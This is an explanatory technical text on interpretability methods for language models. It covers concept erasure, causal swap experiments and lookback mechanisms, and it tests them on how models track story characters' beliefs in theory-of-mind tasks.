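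Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer. Before erasure, BERT identified the right word 94% of the time, because in this test the word was visible in its input.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Share of commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
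| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters to the task, since the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. The clearest case is phrase boundaries, which a probe finds easily even though BERT did slightly better after they were erased. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When BERT predicted hidden words instead, erasing the boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, a little more than removing random directions did.

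The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. It covers only six properties, and their raw probe accuracies aren't comparable. A probe with 93.5% accuracy on types of name beats guessing by 7 points, while one with 76.0% on grammatical roles beats it by 65. Ranking the properties by that margin raises the correlation with damage to 0.77. But ranking them by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by damage, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with grammar.

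### Two controls

The information control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random, as in the last column of the table. Erasing grammatical roles lowered BERT's score by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered it almost as much, so only five points of the loss are specific to the directions the probes found. For fine-grained parts of speech, the specific loss is 44 points. Without this control, grammatical role would look like the most important of the six properties.

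The selectivity control restores the erased label. If performance recovers, the loss of that label is enough to explain the damage. Elazar and colleagues attached a short vector representing the correct label to each erased activation and retrained the output layer to use it. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles had also removed other useful information.

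This control is lenient because the label can give the model information it didn't have before. When BERT had to guess hidden words, giving it their coarse part of speech raised its accuracy to 66.5%, compared with 57.0% before any erasure. The problem would be worse for beliefs, because if the question is what Noor believes, restoring the label for her belief gives the model the answer.

### Removing fewer directions

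INLP removes so much because each round leaves only weaker traces of the label for the next probe, and each projection also deletes everything else that lies along the same direction. For a property with 41 labels, a single round can remove 41 directions.

Mean projection needs no trained probe. For each value of the label, the researcher averages the activations with that value, subtracts the average of all the others, and removes the resulting direction. A label with two values needs only one direction. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, also removes the differences between the averages, but chooses the projection that changes the activations least. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe trained in the usual way can't achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation.

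*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares the three methods on BERT. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after erasing an equal number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
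| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt more than targeted removal in two of the three cases, grammatical roles and fine-grained parts of speech. This is probably because the random control destroyed all or nearly all the information in BERT's representations, though the result would usually be read as a lack of evidence that BERT uses either property. In this replication, INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical roles and 765 for fine-grained parts of speech. Random directions hardly ever line up, so 779 of them fill all 768 dimensions and 765 leave only three. The probes' directions overlap more, so removing them would leave a little more information intact.

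The two newer methods removed between 12 and 45 directions. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than a point, so most of the damage from the targeted removals is specific to the directions removed. Adding the labels back also restored accuracy to about 97% for all three properties, but after INLP it restored accuracy to only 87% for grammatical roles. The estimated importance of a property still depends heavily on the method. Erasing grammatical roles lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

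### Erasing the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasing information with a probe can leave the targeted information in place while also destroying other information the model needs. This can happen even if the targeted information sits in its own part of the activation and a probe could reach 100% accuracy by reading only that part.

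Suppose the first number in an activation stands for what Noor believes (*b*) and the second for what the pitcher holds (*m*), with positive values for oat and negative ones for almond. The training stories include two true-belief cases, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a false-belief case at (3, −1), where the model represents her belief strongly. A probe that reads only the first number classifies all three correctly, and the closest stories lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The slanted probe from before, with weights (0.8, 0.6), also classifies all three correctly, but its closest stories lie at a distance of 1.4. Standard training methods favour a larger distance, so they will produce a slanted probe even though it is no more accurate. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the other information also separates the labels among the cases closest to the boundary.

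Projecting out the slanted direction turns (*b*, *m*) into:

(0.36*b* − 0.48*m*, 0.64*m* − 0.48*b*)

Both numbers now mix Noor's belief with the real contents of the pitcher. A later layer reads only the second number to answer what the pitcher contains. That number did not depend on her belief before the erasure, but now it does. The model may then do worse on both kinds of question, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using the belief. More rounds of projection shrink both numbers towards zero.

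Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use a concept, the classifiers either began to use it or became less accurate. They name amnesic probing among the affected methods.

Mean projection has the same weakness if the stories are unbalanced. If every value of *b* and *m* is 1 or −1 and the two agree in seven stories out of eight, the average activations are (1, 0.75) for oat believers and (−1, −0.75) for almond believers. The difference between them points along (0.8, 0.6), the same slanted direction. LEACE does better here, turning each activation into (0, *m* − 0.75*b*). But the sign of the second number still matches Noor's belief in seven stories out of eight, and a later nonlinear layer could use that. Choosing stories in which belief and reality agree exactly half of the time fixes the problem. The averages are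 then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and mean projection removes the belief without changing anything else.

### Measuring an erasure

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) separately measures completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes the targeted property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Canby and colleagues judge both with a second set of probes trained on separate data. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

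After a perfect erasure of a two-way label, the second probe should give each value a probability of 50%. Completeness is 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the distance between the probe's probability and 50%. If the probe still gives oat 70%, *d* is 0.2 and completeness is 0.6. For selectivity, suppose that a probe for the real contents of the pitcher goes from 90% to 60%. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.63 in this example. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing scores low on reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

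One study tested six methods on whether BERT matches a verb to its subject in sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". The methods had to change how BERT represents the number of the subject ("boy") without changing how it represents the number of the other noun ("keys"). At each method's best setting in the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but moves each activation to the opposite label's side instead of removing the difference between labels, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Three nonlinear methods scored between 0.73 and 0.89 on completeness but at most 0.40 on selectivity. Making any of the methods stronger eventually lowered its selectivity, and none was reliable in every layer.

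INLP's low completeness may be partly due to how completeness was measured. A noun in English is either singular or plural, so no real sentence produces an activation with the number missing, and the second probes were never trained on one. Canby and colleagues think this explains erasure's poor scores more than any particular algorithm does. This may be less of a problem for beliefs, because a story can leave Noor with no opinion about the milk, for example if she has never seen the pitcher. Such stories would provide examples of activations without the belief.

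These scores come from a small, old model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the three established methods it compares all rewrite a property rather than erase it.

### Damaging the weights that matter most

The best-known attempt to disable theory of mind in a language model changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, rather than its activations. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly a model's performance on theory-of-mind items depends on each weight. They selected the few weights in every hundred thousand that matter most for these items, then removed from this set any that also matter for predicting ordinary web text. They replaced each weight left in the set with the average of the others in its matrix. The work later appeared in *npj Artificial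 Intelligence*, but the figures below come from the April 2025 preprint.

The test used stories in which a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and stories in which an object is moved while the character is away. Each kind has a false-belief version and three true-belief versions, such as one in which a friend tells the character what happened. The average score fell in all 14 models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, though in one it fell by only 0.1 points. Random changes to the weights had no such effect.

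The next table separates the results by kind of belief for six of the models, because averages over all the versions don't show which kind of belief question the models got worse at. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57 → 26 | 63 → 57 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
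| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73 → 35 | 62 → 52 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 → 19 | 73 → 52 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78 → 80 | 55 → 42 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 → 39 | 73 → 51 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45 → 37 | 53 → 45 | 7.82 → 7.86 |

False-belief accuracy collapsed in the first three models, which fits the idea that Wu and colleagues found weights for tracking beliefs. Perplexity also rose most in these three, by 16% to 21%. In the other eleven, false-belief accuracy fell by an average of two points and true-belief accuracy by 13. Some of those models started near 20% on false beliefs, so their accuracy had little room to fall. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 78% and improved slightly, while its true-belief accuracy fell by 13 points. Llama-3.2-3B is the best evidence for damage that spares general language ability, because its perplexity hardly changed.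 However, its true-belief accuracy fell about as much as its false-belief accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also found that the altered models were worse at repeating a passage back, especially a long one, and that most lost accuracy on MMLU. The changes mainly affected how attention heads use word positions, and they disrupted the heads' tendency to put most of their attention on the first token. Jamba, a model without rotary position encoding, showed no loss, and its average score rose from 61.8 to 63.4.

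In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, co-author Denghui Zhang suggests that models use their patterns for tracking word positions "to form internal 'beliefs'". The results fit a simpler explanation equally well. A model that loses track of word positions will misread any story in which the order of events matters, even if the story doesn't involve beliefs. To distinguish these explanations, Wu and colleagues could have used the same method to select weights from a task that doesn't involve beliefs, such as stories about out-of-date photographs, and checked whether the model could still answer belief questions after they damaged those weights. They also tried 25 sizes for the list of weights in each model and reported the one that did the most harm, so a fair control using random weights would need to try the same sizes and report the most harmful one.

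### Switching off units

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used photograph-style stories in this way. They borrowed the localizer method from brain imaging, in which neuroscientists compare brain activity during false-belief stories with activity during stories about misleading photographs or signs to find the regions involved in theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues had already adapted the method to language models, but found no strong evidence of a theory-of-mind network with their very small set of stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues built a larger set of 1,400 stories.

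In one story, someone moves a man's keys while he is out running. In a matching control story, printed bus schedules no longer fit the timetable. Both require the model to distinguish an outdated state of affairs from the current one, but only the first involves a belief. In each of 20 models, the researchers selected the units (single numbers in a layer's output) whose values differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total. They set those units to zero and retested the model. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the stories.

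Theory-of-mind accuracy fell with both the selected units and the comparison units, but slightly more with the selected units. The estimated effect was 0.25 for the selected units, which was 0.06 larger than for the comparison units (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.11). If both figures are on the same scale, the comparison units produced about three quarters as much damage as the selected units. The extra damage came mainly from units selected using the false-belief stories and a set of economic games.

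The evidence that the selected units are specific to reasoning about minds is weak. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable drop on two tests of general language ability, but the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.35, so it doesn't exclude a loss larger than the one on theory of mind. Switching off the units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what is where, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. The researchers suggest that theory-of-mind tasks may rely on shared mechanisms for tracking entities.

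Even a perfectly specific result would leave the question about Noor unanswered. The localizer finds units that respond differently to stories with and without beliefs, and such a unit could behave identically whether she believes the milk is oat or almond. Silencing it could therefore stop the model from processing her belief even if the unit never represented what she believes.

### The missing experiment

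The nearest thing to amnesic probing on belief is the result that Sahin and colleagues obtained when they removed a false-belief direction and accuracy stayed level with a random removal. They took out a single direction, so the model may have kept the same information in others. A fuller test would start from four versions of Noor's story:

| Milk at the start | Does Noor see the swap? | Milk now | Noor believes |
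|---|---|---|---|
| Oat | No | Almond | Oat |
| Oat | Yes | Almond | Almond |
| Almond | No | Oat | Almond |
| Almond | Yes | Oat | Oat |

With equal numbers of each version, her belief is independent of each of three facts: the starting milk, the current milk and whether she saw the swap. Erasing the label "believes oat" by mean projection should therefore leave those facts in place. The researcher would erase the label from the end of the story, before the model reads the question, because after that point the label might just be the answer the model is about to give. The erasure would also have to cover every later layer and position, because attention heads could otherwise recompute her belief from the words of the story. The researcher would then train new probes, including nonlinear ones, to check that the belief was gone. As controls, the researcher would separately erase an equal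 number of random directions and an irrelevant label that is just as easy to decode, such as the size of the cup.

If the model uses the erased information, its answers about Noor's belief should stop depending on whether she saw the swap. It should still correctly answer what the pitcher contains now and what it contained at the start. Overall accuracy could be misleading, because a model without information about her belief may name the milk now in the pitcher, which would be wrong in every false-belief story but right in every true-belief one.

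The selectivity control needs a different question because the label reveals what Noor believes. The researcher could vary which milk the customer ordered and ask what Noor will do next. Her belief that the pitcher holds oat milk doesn't determine whether she will use it or fetch another carton, so the model would have to combine the restored label with the order. If erasure has no effect, backup components may have compensated for the lost information. Ablating the components that route belief and reality to the answer is a narrower test of necessity, but it shows only that a component matters, not which information in it matters.

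## Does a belief state copied from another story produce the predicted answer?

It does in short stories about who filled which container. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, copied an activation from one such story into another, and the model gave the answer they had predicted, which was wrong for both stories. A general bias or damage to the model can't easily explain this. It is less clear how much the result has to do with beliefs, because no character in these stories has a false belief.

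### Predictions from a written procedure

Researchers call the method causal abstraction. They first write down a step-by-step procedure that would solve the task and name the activation in the model that should hold each intermediate result. They then give one intermediate result in the procedure the value it would have for a different story, and make the matching change in the model by copying in the corresponding activation from a run on that story. If the procedure and the model keep giving the same answers under such changes, the procedure is an abstraction of the model, meaning that it gets the steps right while leaving out most of the detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory.

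The story that supplies the activation is the donor, and the story that receives it is the recipient. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the program predicts the model's answer after a swap:

accuracy = swaps after which model and program give the same answer / all swaps

If 72 of 80 swaps produce the predicted answer, the accuracy is 90%. Perfect agreement is a very strict standard, so *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as a graded measure of how faithfully a program describes a network.

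A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs that answers all four combinations correctly. Four donors and four recipients make 16 pairs, and swapping either of two intermediate results in each pair makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the program's on six of these, so its accuracy is 81.25%. Either the network doesn't follow the program's steps, or it carries them out in different places than the researchers assumed.

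### The restaurant stories

A swap experiment needs stories in which researchers can change one element and leave the rest intact. BigToM's stories often don't allow this. For example, a story about a flood that starts when someone opens a gate stops making sense if the gate stays closed. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of very simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then answers a question about what one character believes is in one of the containers.

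Under the prompt's instructions, characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The correct answer is therefore "coffee" for Carla's belief about the cup and "unknown" for her belief about the bottle. Some versions add sentences about who can observe whom.

Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models and studied the three that scored above 80% both with and without these added sentences.

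| Model | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |

Many smaller models did far worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 35% and 9%. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model already answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

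### Pointers and addresses

The hypothesised program first gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance, which Prakash and colleagues call an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get the label for first in their category, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get the label for second.

The program uses the labels in an operation called a lookback. The model places one copy of a label, the address, at an earlier word alongside some stored content, and another copy, the pointer, at a later word where it uses that content. An attention head at the later word finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the content stored there.

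Attention heads are well suited to this. A head turns the activation at the later word into a query vector *q* and the activation at each earlier word into a key vector *k*. It gives each earlier word a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*k* / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. If *q*·*k* / √*d* is 6 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer", "coffee" gets 99.8% of the weight that the two words share, so the head copies almost entirely from "coffee" rather than "beer".

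For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, the program runs as follows:

1. While reading the story, the model stores the address "first character, first container" at the word "beer", along with the label "first drink". At "coffee" it stores "second character, second container" and "second drink".
2. The question provides the pointer "second character, second container". This matches the address at "coffee", so the model brings the label "second drink" to the last token of the prompt. This is the binding lookback.
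3. The label "second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the second drink in the story, and the model fetches the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn such a procedure because the story comes before the question. Storing addresses that any later question can use takes less computation than working out every possible answer in advance.

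### Coffee, tea or beer

The most informative experiment tests the answer lookback. In the recipient story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the donor story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both prompts end by asking what Carla believes the cup contains, so the correct answer is "coffee" for the recipient story and "tea" for the donor story.

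Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token (the colon after "Answer") from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time. The predicted answer depends on what the copied activation encodes.

| Content of the copied activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer | Tea |
| A pointer to the first drink in the story | Beer |
| The names in the question, "Carla" and "cup" | Coffee |
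| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |

With the swap at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". With the swap after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. This fits the hypothesis that the last token first holds a pointer to the drink and the model retrieves the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts and doesn't appear in the donor story, so the copied activation can't have carried the word over. It must have contained something that made the later layers select "beer" from the recipient story. If the swap had transferred the donor's answer, the model would have output "tea". Copying the activation at the last layers does produce "tea", which rules out the possibility that the model avoids naming drinks missing from the recipient story.

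The swap also distinguishes a pointer based on order from one based on names. If the pointer referred to "the drink in Carla's cup", the answer would have stayed "coffee", because her cup holds coffee in the recipient story.

One weakness is that the recipient story has only two drinks. If the swap merely disrupted the model's preference for coffee, the model might answer "beer" because it is the only other drink, although it could also answer "unknown". *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using lists of four plain facts about what different people eat. Zhou copied the last-token activation from a list whose question was about a different position. Models then answered with the fact at that position in their own list in 81% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Gemma-3-4B and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. A disrupted model choosing at random among the three wrong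 facts would have done so in at most 33% of cases. When the donor's question was about the same position as the recipient's, as a control, the rates fell to 2%, 14% and 6%, so inserting an activation from another list is not enough to change the answer.

Prakash and colleagues also repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, containers and drinks, and reported the same mechanism. Disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the answer "beer".

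### Testing the earlier steps

Prakash and colleagues tested the binding lookback with a donor story that contained the same two sentences in reverse order. They copied the activation at "beer" in the donor to "beer" in the recipient, and did the same for "coffee". Copying the drink names alone would not change the answer, because the words are identical. If the model had stored the names of the owner and the container with each drink, the answer would not change either, because the beer is in Bob's bottle in both stories. But if it stored order labels, the beer would now be labeled "second character, second container", and the model should answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. It gave this answer most reliably when the activations were copied at layers 33 to 38.

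The next experiment swapped the labels at their source, the words for the characters and containers. If the model recomputes everything else after the swap, the program predicts the same answer, because the pointer and the address both change and still match. If researchers hold the drinks' activations fixed, only the pointer changes, and the program predicts a switch to the other drink. The model's answers switched at layers 20 to 34 with the drinks' activations fixed, but did not switch reliably otherwise. Testing the first prediction is a useful check, because a swap that merely disrupted the model would probably change the answer in both versions.

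Prakash and colleagues also looked for the part of each activation that carries a label. They collected 500 activations, computed the main directions along which they vary, and trained a mask to select a few of these directions. They then replaced only the selected part:

new activation = *W* · donor activation + (*I* − *W*) · recipient activation

Here *W* keeps the component within the selected directions and *I* − *W* keeps the rest. For the answer lookback, swapping the selected part had the same effect as swapping the whole vector. But the training rewarded directions that produced the predicted answer, so this result mainly narrows down where the label is. The whole-vector swap is better evidence that the model uses such a label, because it involved no training.

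### When one character can see the other

The stories with visibility sentences come closer to theory of mind, since the answer depends on what a character could observe. *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, a set of conference slides by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, gives an example. Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The model correctly answers "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. In the donor story, the first character, Carla, can observe the second, Bob. If copying the donor's visibility information makes the model treat Karen as having watched Max, its answer should change to "coffee", a drink the donor story doesn't mention.

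The hypothesis is that the model uses a third lookback, in which it labels the visibility sentence, keeps one copy of the label there as an address and sends another to the question as a pointer. When the two copies match, the model fetches information about the observed character and adds it to what the observing character knows.

| Activations copied from the donor | Layers at which the answer changes as predicted |
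|---|---|
| Visibility sentences | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

At layers 24 to 31, copying the visibility sentences and the question together produces the predicted answer, but copying either alone does not. According to Prakash and colleagues, this is because the pointer has already moved to the question, while the address remains at the visibility sentences. Copying only one of them therefore changes either the address or the pointer, and the two no longer match.

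This gap is the most informative part of the pattern. Copying a whole sentence's activations early in the model is close to editing the sentence, so we would expect the answer to change. Copying the last token's activations very late can carry over an answer the model has already worked out for the donor story.

The gap could also arise if the model uses no pointer and instead moves the visibility information to the question in small portions between layers 24 and 31. A single swap in the middle of this range would then replace only the portions that had already arrived or only those still to come. If the answer changes only when most of the information comes from the donor, only the double swap would change it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could change the query and key vectors that match pointers to addresses without changing the transferred information.

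Prakash and colleagues do not establish what the visibility lookback fetches. They suspect it is the observed character's ordering label, which the model can use to look up what that character did. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the accuracy of the swap fell, and it stayed low even after the layer where they think the character labels have formed. This suggests that the sentence gathers something important from the earlier text, but they call their account of what it gathers speculation. In a story with two characters, a flag meaning "this character knows about both containers" would produce the same answers as the label. Visibility stories with three characters could distinguish the flag from the label, but none of the three models solved them reliably.

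### Back to Noor

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, including Noor's story. In their example, the correct answer for Noor is "almond milk", the second of the story's two states. The donor is an unrelated story whose correct answer is its first state, "thrilling plot". When they replaced the last token's activations with the donor's at layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", and when they did so after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". "Oat milk" is again wrong for both stories and couldn't have come from the donor.

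The interpretation is less certain than for the drinks. In Noor's story, the first state is also the original one, and the second is the current one. The copied activation might therefore mean "the first state mentioned", as hypothesized, or "the state before the change", and both lead to oat milk. The second meaning can't apply to CausalToM's stories, where nothing changes, but the labels may differ between the two datasets. Prakash and colleagues found that the directions carrying the pointer at the last token differ significantly between the datasets, so an edit built from restaurant stories may not work on Noor's.

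Prakash and colleagues also swapped visibility information between true-belief and false-belief stories, which should change the answer from one milk to the other. The pattern resembled the earlier one. Copying the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, copying the question worked after layer 26, and copying both worked at every layer. This experiment is the most relevant to false beliefs, because the answer depends on whether a character missed a change. They call their BigToM evidence preliminary because the stories did not allow them to repeat every experiment.

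### How much of this is about belief?

In CausalToM, each container is filled only once. A character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it, so no belief is out of date. Whenever the answer is a drink, "What does the cup contain?" has the same answer as the question about Carla's belief. The change from "coffee" to "beer" therefore shows that the model uses a pointer to retrieve the drink, but it doesn't show that the pointer stands for a belief. Zhou obtained similar results with plain facts, and Sahin and colleagues found that similar attention heads retrieve the answer in stories about beliefs and stories about photographs.

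The answer "unknown" separates belief from fact in these stories, but the program that Prakash and colleagues published for the stories without visibility sentences has no step that produces it. If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer "second character, first container" matches neither address, and the program doesn't specify what happens then. Some of their swaps changed "unknown" to a drink by making the pointer match an address. These swaps suggest that a failed match leads to "unknown" but don't show how the model produces the word.

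Stories in which things change may also need more than two order labels. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that when objects move several times, models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, instead of updating a record as they read. This fits the idea that models look things up only after the question. But they then have to combine several events, which a single pointer to the first or second state can't do. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, treat the lookback as one of two routes by which a believed value reaches the same place in the model.

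### Longer stories and wrong answers

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that order-based pointers become unreliable in longer lists, based on tests of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Its donor lists are designed so that each rival account predicts a different answer. In the recipient list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. After the swap, a pointer to the second position leads to jam, a pointer to Ann leads to ale, and a pointer to the word "pie" leads to pie. If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea.

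With 20 people in the list, the position pointer dominated only near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the model relied more on names and on direct pointers to the answer. A program that used only exact positions scored 0.44 on average at predicting the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. That is worse than the 0.50 scored by treating every option as equally likely. A program that combined all three kinds of pointer scored 0.95. The two lookbacks may be a good description of how a model handles short stories but miss much of what it does with a long conversation involving many people.

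Testing only stories that the model answers correctly leaves out few cases in these experiments, because the three models got only 3% to 12% wrong. It leaves out more when the questions are harder. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of questions about one character's belief, but only 32.5% of questions that nest four beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is.

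You and colleagues also examined wrong answers in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by hiding paragraphs of the story from the model's attention. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer at least 160,000 times less likely. Among wrong answers to questions with four nested beliefs, 75% of Gemma's and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter version of the question, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" For these errors, hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, so the models were still retrieving evidence from the story, but for the wrong chain of beliefs.

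## Can a belief label be perfectly decodable and still not drive the answer?

A label can be perfectly decodable at the same word as the information that drives the answer without being part of that information. Steele and colleagues showed this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". At the colour words, a probe distinguished belief from reality with perfect accuracy, but the directions that controlled which colour the model named worked almost equally well for both. The model chose between Anna's belief and reality at the end of the question. The experiments never changed the label itself, so the model may still use it to find the right colour.

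### A cup with two colours

Each story has two sentences in random order. One gives a character's belief about an object's colour, and the other gives its real colour. The model then completes one of three prompts. If Anna thinks a red cup is blue, the correct completion is "blue" for "Anna thinks the cup is" and "red" for "In fact the cup is". The third prompt, "The cup is", doesn't specify whose view to give, and models complete it with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases.

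Unlike in the restaurant stories, the belief here contradicts the facts, so a model can't answer both questions just by looking up the cup's colour or repeating the last colour it read.

Most of the models were base models, which have only learned to continue text, so they needed a few solved examples at the start of the prompt. Steele and colleagues worded these examples differently from the test stories so that copying the examples' pattern wouldn't help.

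### Training a swap

They used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the colour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. An ordinary swap replaces a whole activation or certain numbers in it, which can fail when a model spreads one piece of information over several numbers.

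Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that checks whether two statements are both true. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes two numbers from them:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the inputs (1, 1) and 0.60 for (0, 1), so both answers are correct. Suppose we copy *h*₁ from the first run into the second to try to switch the first statement to true. The sum rises only to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The swap fails because *h*₁ mixes both statements. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates the statements, and swapping the first of the new coordinates changes the answer to "true".

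In a real model, nobody knows in advance how to rotate the axes, so the method learns the rotation. The researcher starts with a few directions at right angles to each other and swaps only the part of the activation along them, as Prakash and colleagues did with the directions that carry a label. The researcher then adjusts the directions, while leaving the model unchanged, to make the answer implied by the donor more probable. After training on many pairs of stories, the researcher tests the directions on new pairs. These directions can differ greatly from those a probe finds, because they are trained to change the model's answer rather than to predict a label.

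The directions don't necessarily represent what the researcher was looking for. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found directions that behaved in every swap like a relation between two words, such as "taxi" implying "car". A second search within those directions recovered the identity of one of the words with 97% to 98% accuracy, so BERT had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

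### One slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues trained one set of directions to control answers about Anna's belief and another to control answers about reality. They then tried each set on the other question. To calculate transfer, they subtracted the effect of random directions from the set's effect on each question, then divided the result for the other question by the result for its own. If the belief directions change every belief answer and 95% of reality answers, and random directions change 3% of each, transfer is (95 − 3) / (100 − 3), or 0.95.

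| Model | Correct on belief | Correct on reality | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The directions that hold the believed colour are therefore nearly interchangeable with those that hold the real colour. Steele and colleagues call them a value slot. Transfer was 0.94 when they replaced colours with materials in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five depths, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model.

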